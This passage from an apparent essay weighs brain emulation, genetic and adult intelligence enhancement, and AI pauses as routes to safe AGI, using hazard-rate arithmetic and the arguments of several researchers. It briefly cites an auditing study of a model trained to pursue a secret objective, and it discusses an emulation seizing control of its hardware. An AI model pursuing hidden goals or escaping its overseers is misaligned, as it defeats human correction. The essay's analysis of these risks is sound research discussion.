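The drives depend on a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own wiring. Replying to Benson-Tilsen in 2026, Byrnes estimated that scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map would help scientists choose the most important groups, but they would still need experiments to learn what each one does.

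Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these structures could guide the design of an AI's rewards. Payne works at E11 Bio, so he has a professional interest in this conclusion.

His own organisation's promises also cast some doubt on the idea that maps are safe. E11 Bio (2024) wrote that a mouse map could improve AI safety, but also that it could reveal "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" with human-like abilities such as continual learning. Byrnes expects cortical maps to help little with this kind of ability. They can't both be right, and Flourish is spending money on the assumption that Byrnes is wrong. A cautious programme could map the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the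 cortex later.

Brain maps might also shorten the time between brain-like AI and a full emulation. Byrnes thinks that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could also build brain-like AI, and that somebody will do so before anyone emulates a brain. If a complete human connectome were already available by then, emulation might follow soon after. But it could still take years, because AI developers could replace any part of the brain they didn't understand with something artificial, whereas an emulation would have to reproduce how that part actually works. The most efficient way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might also differ from the brain's own way, in which case a person's memories could not be transferred without losses.

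Byrnes restates this view in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He contrasts it with the idea, which he associates with Dalrymple and Robin Hanson, that people could upload a brain without first understanding how it works. If they are right, developing emulation might reveal less about intelligence.

### An estimate of one day

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. He assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, so a year of it brings AGI forward by about 11 days. The $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

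365 days × 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8 days

His low and high assumptions give 0.2 and 4 days. The 3% figure draws on a list of 20 major advances in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Neuroscience led directly to two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used on images, both from before 1990. Five more have a loose connection to the brain. The other 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) also describes neuroscience and AI as having become more separate.

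Even the first mathematical model of a network of neurons, the founding idea behind artificial neural networks, was not very faithful to biology. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired.

By the same calculation, Flourish's $500 million would bring AGI forward by four days, and a $30 billion programme to emulate a human brain would bring it forward by nearly eight months. So the one-day estimate depends on the small budget as well as the weak link between the two fields.

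The calculation also assumes that emulation research helps AI no more than other relevant neuroscience does, which Benson-Tilsen denies. He worries about a project that comes close to success, and no past project has. Binder does consider a 20% chance per decade of a sudden discovery that saves AI developers five years, which averages out to 10% of progress instead of 3%. The $100 million then speeds up AGI by two to three days on average. But that average combines a large chance that the money changes nothing with a tiny chance that it brings AGI forward by years.

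The danger of a leak also depends on how soon AGI would arrive without it. If AI companies automate their own research in 2027, no brain project can help them much before then. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the possibility that timelines are already too short for leaks to matter. Leaks matter most if current AI methods stall for lack of new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen thinks they may. Emulation also has its best chance of arriving before AGI in that case, so anyone hopeful about emulation for that reason should take leaks seriously.

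### Whether a copy would keep its values

An emulated person's values could be wrong from the start. Binder thinks an upload whose learning rules were slightly off could turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane". There is also no scientific consensus on what would make a digital brain "good enough", according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

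Shulman took this risk seriously in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012). With enough computing power, the first emulations could multiply quickly and design more capable successors, so it would matter a great deal whether they were mentally stable, loyal and humane. As his title suggests, one possible remedy is to have flawed emulations help build better ones, but people would then have to check work by researchers they didn't trust, a problem they already have with AI.

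Even a perfect copy of someone who has behaved well among equals for 50 years might not behave well, because it would live in conditions that no human has experienced. It would have a simulated body or none, might think several times faster than its family and friends, and could meet copies of itself. The owners of its hardware could reset or alter it at will. If it took control of the hardware, it could become more powerful than any ruler in history. Benson-Tilsen warns that an uploaded person would be both very powerful and disconnected from the rest of humanity.

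Competition could also change emulated people without anyone intending it. If employers could copy whichever version of a worker produced the most, versions with fewer friendships and scruples might spread. Salamon credits Bostrom with an early account of this danger, in which work skills can be separated from the human qualities that usually come with them.

The most obvious remedy for drift in an emulation's values is to restart it regularly. An emulation that returned to its saved state after every week of experience could never drift for more than a week, but it would also forget that week's work. It could leave notes for its successor, but these are a poor substitute for years of practice with a difficult problem. In the extreme case, an emulation would learn nothing long-term. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* compares this to the patient H.M., who could not form new memories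 after brain surgery in 1953. Such an emulation would keep its values but could make little progress in research that takes months.

Running emulated researchers more slowly would make them less useful but easier to trust. At 1,000 times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give them 4,000 years of experience, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind. At five times human speed, it would give them 20 years, and people often keep their basic values for that long.

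In his dialogue with Dalrymple, Sandberg offers another reason for confidence, which is that human minds usually go wrong in ways that other people recognise. This would help only if the emulation worked like a brain. Sandberg contrasts such an emulation with a "humanish" system, which would only simulate a person.

The dialogue discusses one possible system of this kind, a large AI model that learns to predict brain activity instead of words. Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that it could be powerful without being aligned. Dalrymple thought it would be slightly better than a model trained on text, because brain activity contains more information about how a person arrives at their words. But he thought it could easily behave wrongly in situations unlike its training data. Their concern supports Benson-Tilsen's warning about filling gaps with machine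 learning.

### The second transition, from emulations to AI

If human researchers can build AGI, emulated ones can probably build it faster. Salamon accepts this and says that emulation "is not a stable state". It could lead to totalitarian rule, human extinction, or rapid growth in machine intelligence that people might or might not control. She thinks emulation is worth pursuing if it improves the odds of a good outcome, even though somebody would still have to align AI afterwards.

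Simple arithmetic shows how much emulations would have to help. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives without them, e the chance that emulations cause a catastrophe themselves, and b the chance that AI causes one after emulated researchers have prepared for it:

total risk with emulation first = e + (1 − e) × b

This is lower than a only if b is less than (a − e)/(1 − e). If a is 20% and e is 5%, b must be below 15.8%, so the emulations would have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth just to break even. If e is 10% instead, b must be below 11.1%, and they would have to cut the danger nearly in half. The percentages are only examples, and the formula leaves out any harm from leaked research.

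Emulated researchers might achieve such a reduction if they used their extra thinking time well and agreed to proceed carefully. Copies of one person might find it easier to cooperate than rival companies do. But a society with many fast workers would have more money to spend on AI, and some of its researchers would be reckless. A commenter under Byrnes's essay points out that even well-intentioned AI systems could invent dangerous successors before anyone had set up protections against them, and that emulated people could make the same mistake.

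Improving an emulation until it became superintelligent would avoid the need for a separate AI, but only if nobody built one first. Binder expects ordinary AI to be cheaper and easier to improve, so everyone would have to delay it until the emulation caught up. He considers this unlikely without a worldwide moratorium on AI development.

If AGI arrives first, emulations can neither cause the transition nor guide it from the beginning. Salamon mentions a middle course in which people use a partly controlled AGI to create emulations, which then help design more advanced AI. This fits the likely order of events better than her original plan, but people would have to keep control of the first AGI until the emulations were ready.

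### Inspecting a brain and inspecting an AI model

Binder also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI model. He argues that developers can see more of what happens inside language models and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them.

Researchers would have as much access to an emulation as to an AI model, because both are software. They could record every simulated neuron, which they can't do in a living brain, and replay the same moment with one neuron switched off. The two differ in size, cost and experience. An AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, while an emulation that kept all its synapses would need 3.5 petabytes, 1,750 times as much. A thousand one-hour interviews with an emulation would cost $8 million to $40 million. Developers can also retrain an AI model that behaves badly,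 but if they made major changes to an emulated person, the result might no longer be the person they had chosen to trust.

AI researchers have practised finding hidden motives. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, all with access to the model's parameters and training data. Emulation researchers could try something similar with animals. One team would teach a fly to avoid a particular smell and then scan its brain, and a second team would try to work out from the emulation what the fly had learned. Nobody can do this yet, so for now the evidence favours Binder.

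Emulations still have one advantage in their evolved human drives, which rule out many of the strange goals an AI might have. Binder replies that language models have already learned a detailed picture of human values from human writing, and that researchers can ask living people about the rest. This is a good reason not to build an emulation just to find out what people value, but it is a weaker reply to those who want an agent that holds human values, since a model can describe those values accurately without holding them.

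He is also sceptical about improving an emulation in stages. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, changes large enough to make an emulation superintelligent could alter its personality much more. Developers might find these effects harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose structure they had designed. Small steps and frequent tests would reduce this risk, but each test would have to last long enough to reveal slow changes in character.

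### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Byrnes suggests that he and Benson-Tilsen may differ mainly in how they weigh delaying AGI against solving alignment. Both want to do both, and most of their disagreement is about how likely each is to succeed. Benson-Tilsen thinks current alignment research has almost no chance of success, while treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly. Byrnes thinks such a delay is extremely unlikely, so he accepts a small risk of speeding up AI in return for research that would probably yield important insights about alignment.

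They also disagree about whether anyone can judge such bargains. Benson-Tilsen says that many people have promised a lot of safety in return for a little extra AI progress, and that funders failed to foresee the harm that resulted. He compares the choice to shopping for a used car. There is probably a good one on the lot, but the buyer can't tell which it is and should go elsewhere. Byrnes calls this an overreaction and wants to judge each proposal on its merits. If Flourish and similar companies gain nothing from cortical maps over the next few years, Byrnes's position will look much stronger.

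Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen have different standards for success. Byrnes would be content with an AI that had a good disposition, even if nobody could predict what it would eventually decide, just as people leave the future to their children without controlling it. Benson-Tilsen wants to understand how an AI's aims could survive while it rethinks and improves itself. How much uncertainty about the long-term future people should accept is a value judgment that no experiment can settle.

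Many of the methods that would make emulations safer would be cruel if emulations are conscious. Researchers would confine copies, put them under stress, erase their memories and delete the ones that failed. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning AI systems, emulations included, may conflict with treating them ethically. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) examines how vulnerable conscious emulations would probably be. The original person could consent before the scan, but a copy might change its mind after waking up and have no way to leave.

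Criminals could also make a stolen emulation suffer, in as many copies as their computers could run. The enormous cost would limit this at first, but it would become easier as hardware improved. Someone who gives this danger enough weight could reasonably want to delay emulation even if it would make AI safer.

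## What slower human routes are worth if AI comes first or is paused

Genetic enhancement and brain emulation will probably arrive too late to help align the first AGI. They could still matter if AGI takes decades longer than most forecasters expect, or if governments stop its development for long enough. Benson-Tilsen has calculated the value of having enhanced people sooner and thinks enhancement work deserves far more money. Binder has done the same for emulations and thinks large investments are probably not worthwhile. Their mathematics is almost identical, so they disagree because they put different numbers into it.

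### What ten years are worth

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen uses constant hazard rates for AGI to estimate what faster progress on enhancement is worth. He starts with 5% a year and supposes that enhanced people would eventually find a way to save the world from AGI. If they would have succeeded in year 50 and extra funding lets them succeed in year 40, the funding makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived in between:

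0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.052

The ten years therefore cut the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, they cut it by about 1 point, which Benson-Tilsen still considers very valuable. At 30% a year, the reduction is close to zero, because the chance that AGI arrives in that decade and not before is about one in 1.6 million.

A hazard rate of 30% gives AGI an 83% chance of arriving within five years, which is close to what some forecasters now believe. But hardly anyone would expect the same 30% to apply every year for half a century. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, current methods have probably run into a serious obstacle, and the yearly chance after that should be lower. A mixture of two forecasts describes this better. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives within five years and a 20% chance that the hazard rate is only 3% a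 year:

0.2 × (0.97^40 − 0.97^50) = 0.2 × 0.078 ≈ 0.016

The ten years are then worth 1.6 points. The mixture and the constant 30% give nearly the same forecast for the next five years, but the values they give for the ten years differ by a factor of 25,000.

| Forecast | AGI within 5 years | Success in year 40, not 50 | Method ready in year 10, not 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 14% | 7.8 points | 5.8 points |
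| 5% a year | 23% | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% a year | 41% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 30% a year | 83% | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |
| 80% within 5 years, otherwise 3% a year | 83% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 80% within 5 years, otherwise spread evenly over the next 50 | 80% | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The last column uses a more detailed model that Benson-Tilsen published in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). Once someone has invented a method of enhancement, nothing happens for 20 years while the first children grow up. They then work through ten stages of research, one after another, each lasting two years on average. Solving alignment therefore takes about 40 years from the invention. At a hazard rate of 5%, the chance that AGI stays away for that long is only 13.5%, so having the method in year 10 instead of year 20 is worth:

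0.135 × (0.95^10 − 0.95^20) ≈ 0.032

The gain from succeeding in year 40 instead of year 50 is largest, at about 8 points, when the hazard rate is 2.2% a year. At lower rates the gain shrinks, because AGI becomes likely to arrive after both dates. According to Mother Jones (2026), Benson-Tilsen puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%. That works out to slightly under 1% a year, which gives a gain of about 6 points.

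All these results depend on the chance that AGI still doesn't exist in the 2060s, and AI progress in 2026 is poor evidence about that. Benson-Tilsen is right that someone can expect AGI very soon and still value a slow plan, but the plan's value comes entirely from the cases in which that expectation is wrong.

### What the hazard-rate model leaves out

The 2022 model assumes that AGI always ends in catastrophe without the plan and never does once the plan has succeeded. Benson-Tilsen calls the first assumption a simplification and says readers should scale the results down. If the risk of catastrophe from AGI is 20% without enhanced people and 10% with them, the correct multiplier is the difference, 0.1. The gain then falls from 5.2 points to 0.5 at a hazard rate of 5%, and from 1.6 points to 0.16 for the mixture.

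The scaling may need to be steeper in the cases that matter most. If AGI arrives in year 45, ordinary researchers will have had 45 years to work on alignment, with better tools and much more experience of AI, and may have solved it. That would leave less for enhanced people to add. Benson-Tilsen would reply that 50 years is not long for a problem this difficult, and he compares it to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon.

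The model also assumes the ten-year figure. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, his essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) could increase the danger from AGI, Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. He was replying to a commenter who guessed about 50 years and expected a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempted larger changes. If regulators insist on that, extra money would save much less than ten years, because it can't make children grow up faster.

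### A pause that may collapse

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder doubts that emulations could matter if AI development continues freely. He therefore considers a scenario in which governments recognise the danger around the time of AGI and agree to a worldwide pause. Researchers then use existing AI to help build emulations, which takes T months, and the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Earlier investment that gets the emulations ready Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months.

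The chance that the pause lasts for T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it collapses in the next Δ months is roughly hΔ. The value of the time gained is therefore:

V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

A very stable pause makes V small because the emulations arrive in time anyway. A very fragile one also makes it small because the pause collapses long before they are ready. To find the best case, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

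dV/dh = Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

V_max = Δ/(eT)

The investment is therefore most valuable when the average pause lasts as long as the emulations take to build. Binder uses 12 months for T and 0.3 months for Δ, which gives a maximum V of 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. If the average pause lasted four years, V would be 0.5%, and if it lasted two months, only 0.04%. Because nobody can set the pause to the ideal length, Binder uses 0.3% for V.

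The 0.3 months is his estimate of the time $100 million would save. He estimates that all emulation research done before AGI would save only half a month to three months afterwards, because AI would quickly redo most of it. If AGI is five years away, he expects the field to spend about $250 million by then, and $100 million would be roughly a third of the total. If AGI is 20 years away, the field's work saves more time, but $100 million pays for a much smaller share of it. His estimate for $100 million is between 0.1 and 0.3 months in every case he considers.

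He then multiplies by a 1% chance that a useful pause happens at all, and by a 10-point reduction in risk if the emulations arrive before it ends:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. He thinks $10 million might be worth spending, since the first few projects would save the most time per dollar, but he thinks $1 billion would be a poor use of money.

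Benson-Tilsen's model has the same structure, with the arrival of AGI in place of the collapse of the pause. Shortening a 40-year wait by 10 years gives a maximum gain of 10/(2.718 × 40), or 9 percentage points. The exact figure is 8 points, because the formula is accurate only for small gains. The 9-point figure is ten times Binder's 0.9 points because Benson-Tilsen assumes that funding saves a quarter of the waiting time, and Binder a fortieth.

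The rest of the gap comes mostly from the 1% probability Binder gives to a useful pause. For $1 billion, Binder's method gives a reduction in risk of five in a million. If the same sum brought enhancement forward by ten years, Benson-Tilsen's method would give about five in a thousand at a hazard rate of 5%, even with the same 10-point limit on what enhanced people could achieve. The 1% accounts for a factor of 100 in that roughly thousandfold difference.

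### Is 1% the right chance of a useful pause?

Binder gets the 1% by multiplying two guesses, neither derived from evidence. The first is a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would offer a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply. The second is a 10% chance, given the first, that the danger is serious enough and international cooperation strong enough to sustain a pause. If both were 25%, the product would be about 6%, and $100 million would look slightly better per dollar than the $10 million investment he thinks might be worth making.

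The second guess also depends partly on the first. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a costly pause if they knew how they would use it, and a promising emulation programme could give them a reason to pause. Binder's calculation does not include this effect.

His pause also has to come when AI is already good enough to help build a human emulation in about a year, but governments can still stop anyone from improving the AI. The same AI systems could probably help to improve themselves, so this pause would be unusually hard to enforce, and 10% may be too high.

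A pause that began before AGI would be easier to enforce, but human researchers would then have to do most of the work. On Schons's optimistic dates, that would take about 22 years. Because the field's budget is small, $100 million might save a whole year. If the pause lasted 22 years on average, the formula gives 1/(2.718 × 22), or 1.7%, nearly twice Binder's best case. If it lasted five years on average, the formula gives only 0.2%.

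Binder's conclusion still holds under most of these changes for the scenario he describes. It applies much less to a long pause that starts early, which is what the strongest supporters of human enhancement want.

### Halting AI first and enhancing people afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to shut down the development of more advanced AI and then invest heavily in making people smarter. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were often wrongly sure they understood how to make gold. People can usually recover from such mistakes, but a mistake in aligning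 a superintelligence could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein could notice when they were fooling themselves and would expect an idea to work only when it would. They note that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They do not want to hand the alignment problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so others could understand them and judge whether they were kind.

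The case for enhancing human intelligence is weakest where it assumes that greater intelligence brings better judgement. Einstein was right about relativity but spent decades on a unified theory that did not work, and the studies of gifted children do not settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they call it one of several options that deserve funding.

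They are much more certain that a shutdown should come before enhancement. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving until 2028 or 2032, because even greatly enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares trying to keep pace this way to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. They also invite people who reject enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

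Benson-Tilsen agrees that stopping AGI comes first but asks, "what is a pause for?" He thinks governments could control large training runs, which need huge data centres, but not theoretical research, which people can do on ordinary computers, so new ideas would keep accumulating during a pause. If nobody used the time to find a lasting solution, the pause would only postpone the danger.

He adds that bringing the solution forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. This is correct in his model, provided that the pause stops AGI completely and work on the solution continues. What matters then is the number of unprotected years before the solution arrives:

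chance of reaching the solution = (1 − h)^(unprotected years)

At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the world can go about 13 years without a pause and still have an even chance of avoiding the hazard. At 30%, it can go fewer than two. If the genetic route takes 40 years, a pause has to cover about 26 of them in the first case and 38 in the second. If AGI is close, a pause of five or ten years followed by unrestricted development would therefore do almost nothing for the genetic route, though it could help alignment researchers who are already at work.

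If researchers keep publishing better algorithms during a pause, AGI could arrive very quickly once the pause ends, and a year of pause would then provide less than a year of safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the same concern about computer hardware, which could keep improving while nobody is allowed to use it for larger AI models.

### Aligning AI first

Many people who worry about AI would rather fund alignment directly. A commenter under *New cause area* says that creating smarter people who might then solve the problem is a very indirect strategy. The commenter would align AI first and then let it develop human enhancement, because it could do so faster and more safely than people could.

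This makes sense if today's researchers have a good chance of success, but otherwise it assumes a solution to the problem that enhancement was meant to solve. Benson-Tilsen responds by asking whether one more person would help most as the 3,000th working on AI safety, the 300th on regulation or the third on enhancement.

Under the mixture of forecasts, the value of getting enhanced people sooner depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If they would cut the risk from AGI by 10 percentage points, getting them ten years sooner lowers the expected risk by 0.16 points. Alignment work that helps only if AGI arrives within five years has an 80% chance of being useful, so it would do as much good if it cut the risk in that case by 0.2 points. If catastrophe is otherwise certain and enhanced people would prevent it, the alignment work would have to cut the risk by about 2 points. Benson-Tilsen has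 so little hope for current alignment research that even 2 points seems like a lot to him, but someone who thinks AI companies might succeed with existing methods would expect it to achieve 0.2 points easily.

A person can support both, but the two kinds of work need different skills, so a geneticist who moved into AI safety might contribute very little. The comparison matters most to funders, whose money could go to either.

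### How enhancement could make things worse

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to look for reasons to stop his own work. He says he does not believe many of its arguments, at least as stated, but that some give him "real pause".

The most serious concern about enhancing human intelligence is that smarter people would speed up AI. Theoretical AI research would gain a lot from extra intelligence because it depends heavily on difficult ideas. Large companies would also gain, since they can attract brilliant graduates with high salaries and prestige. Regulation would gain much less, because explaining the danger, persuading voters and negotiating treaties take time however clever the participants are.

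Suppose that AGI is 20 years away, solving alignment would take 30 years, and a treaty strong enough to prevent AGI would take 10. If enhanced people triple the speed of all research but not treaty negotiations, AGI arrives in under 7 years and alignment is solved in 10. Alignment still comes too late, and so does the treaty, which would have come in time without enhancement.

Benson-Tilsen's detailed model allows a rough test of how large this effect would have to be. In that model, enhanced researchers work for about 20 years before they solve alignment. Suppose that they finish in year 40, and that without them someone else would finish in year 50. If their presence raises the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 7.4% during those 20 years, the whole benefit disappears:

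0.95^20 × 0.926^20 ≈ 0.95^50

An increase of about half is easy to imagine if a shortage of good ideas is holding up AGI. AGI is also most likely to be late in that situation, which gives enhancement its best chance of helping. Enhancement work could therefore do the most good and the most harm in the same circumstances.

Alignment research may also benefit less from extra talent than AI development does. AI developers can try many ideas at once, see quickly which ones work and combine them. In Benson-Tilsen's view, alignment researchers have to absorb a long list of known difficulties before they can contribute anything, and they need patience and humility, which IQ tests hardly measure. If so, adding many moderately bright people would help AI development more than alignment, which would benefit from a few extraordinary people. This is a reason to doubt the value of weak enhancement, such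 as choosing the best of ten embryos, which would mostly produce slightly brighter people.

Another commenter on the essay doubts that intelligence helps much with the choices that matter, because almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 work on the dangers of AI, though the subject is now well known. But few people of any ability change careers because of a global risk, so this does not show that intelligence makes no difference. A better test would compare how often people of different abilities take the problem seriously after studying it.

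Benson-Tilsen compares capability without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The commenter on *New cause area* proposed free enhancement for people who also accept a "moral" upgrade. Someone would have to define good character, measure it and know how to increase it, and each of those seems harder than raising intelligence.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen defends enhancement with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly right, so more intelligence is probably better. A good reply, from his second essay, is that laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could weaken them. The reversal test is therefore more convincing for slow, widespread gains than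 for the sudden appearance of a few geniuses.

### Who would get the enhancement, and who would control it

Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be unworkable and unjust. Wide access might also make AI safer, since a majority that opposes reckless AI development would become more capable along with the minority that pursues it.

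Current prices suggest that access will start unequal. Mother Jones reports that Nucleus charges a few thousand dollars for embryo screening, on top of IVF. Public funding could narrow the gap. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, mainly to prevent a fatal inherited disease, so a national programme is possible where voters want one.

Unequal access between countries could be more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen worries that if a government saw a rival enhancing its children and keeping the method secret, it might rush to build AGI before those children grew up. A critic on *New cause area* argues that groups who consider others genetically inferior have usually mistreated them, and that an enhanced population would do the same. Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced children to be too varied and too geographically spread out to form a separate group. That is plausible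 if many families use the technology, but much less so if only a few rich ones do.

The early investors in enhancement also overlap with those in AI. Mother Jones lists Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the backers of genetic optimisation companies. Altman and his husband helped fund Preventive, an embryo-editing company that started with $30 million and says it aims only to prevent disease. If such investors controlled both the strongest AI and the best enhancement, smarter people might not act as an independent check on AI companies.

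Efforts to make people more intelligent have so far attracted limited funding. Bootstrap Bio, which openly hoped to modify intelligence, told Mother Jones that it had closed for lack of funds. Scarce funding makes it more likely that funders will have a large say in how people use the technology.

Enhanced people could become too powerful. If the first of them formed a close community, they might share the same mistakes, and everyone else might trust them too much to object. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in well-designed institutions. Choosing people for their altruism works better with adults than with embryos, whose character nobody can know in advance.

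### If AGI is a few years away

If AGI arrives by about 2031, nobody will have been born through strong genetic selection, and adult enhancement will have had time for at most two or three rounds of experiments. Binder thinks the emulation field is too small to use a large sum of money in under five years, so extra funding would not help there either. Alignment and control would depend on today's adults, working with AI tools that are often faster than they are and sometimes better.

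If AI comes first, the most useful work would be to test AI systems, restrict what they can do unsupervised and prepare institutions for sudden change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could change the world faster than institutions can respond, so people need to settle important rules in advance. The slower routes would still be useful after AGI if people remained in control. People could then ask AI to help with emulation or enhancement, though scanning a brain would still take months and enhanced children would still take years to grow up.

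### If AGI is 10 to 20 years away

If AGI arrived between 2036 and 2046, it would still come before children with strongly improved genes could grow up. Even if $1 billion in funding produced a working method between 2031 and 2036, the first of these children would turn 15 between 2047 and 2052. Children whose parents chose among ten embryos in 2026 would be at most 19 in 2046, and the selection would have raised their IQ by a few points.

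Methods for enhancing adults would have a real chance of working, because there would be time for five to ten rounds of two-year experiments. Their most valuable result would probably be a few experienced researchers who were better at spotting errors in AI-written safety work. Nobody has yet shown that any adult method can do this, so planning AI oversight around it would be unwise. The extra decade would be more certain to help ordinary alignment researchers, who could study several more generations of AI before facing one they could not control.

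### If a pause lasts for decades

A long pause would change the value of every slow route. In 40 years, a genetic programme could produce adults who had spent a decade or more on alignment, and by Schons's dates human emulation would become possible. People could work out a theory of alignment before building anything dangerous, which would allow the careful thinking that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Controlling AI would also be easier, because the strongest systems would stay roughly as capable as when the pause began and researchers would have decades to study them.

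If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that smarter people could also help maintain the pause by designing better treaties and curing diseases without superhuman AI. Faster medical progress would remove one of the main arguments for ending the pause early.

However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying superintelligence reduces the total risk only if AI accounts for a large part of it, because other threats continue during the delay. If wars, engineered diseases and other disasters together have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a 40-year pause adds about 4 percentage points to the risk. At 0.5% a year, it adds about 18 points, which would cancel most of the benefit of removing a 20% risk from AI. Enhanced people might reduce those other dangers too, but they would be children for the first 20 years or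 so of a genetic programme.
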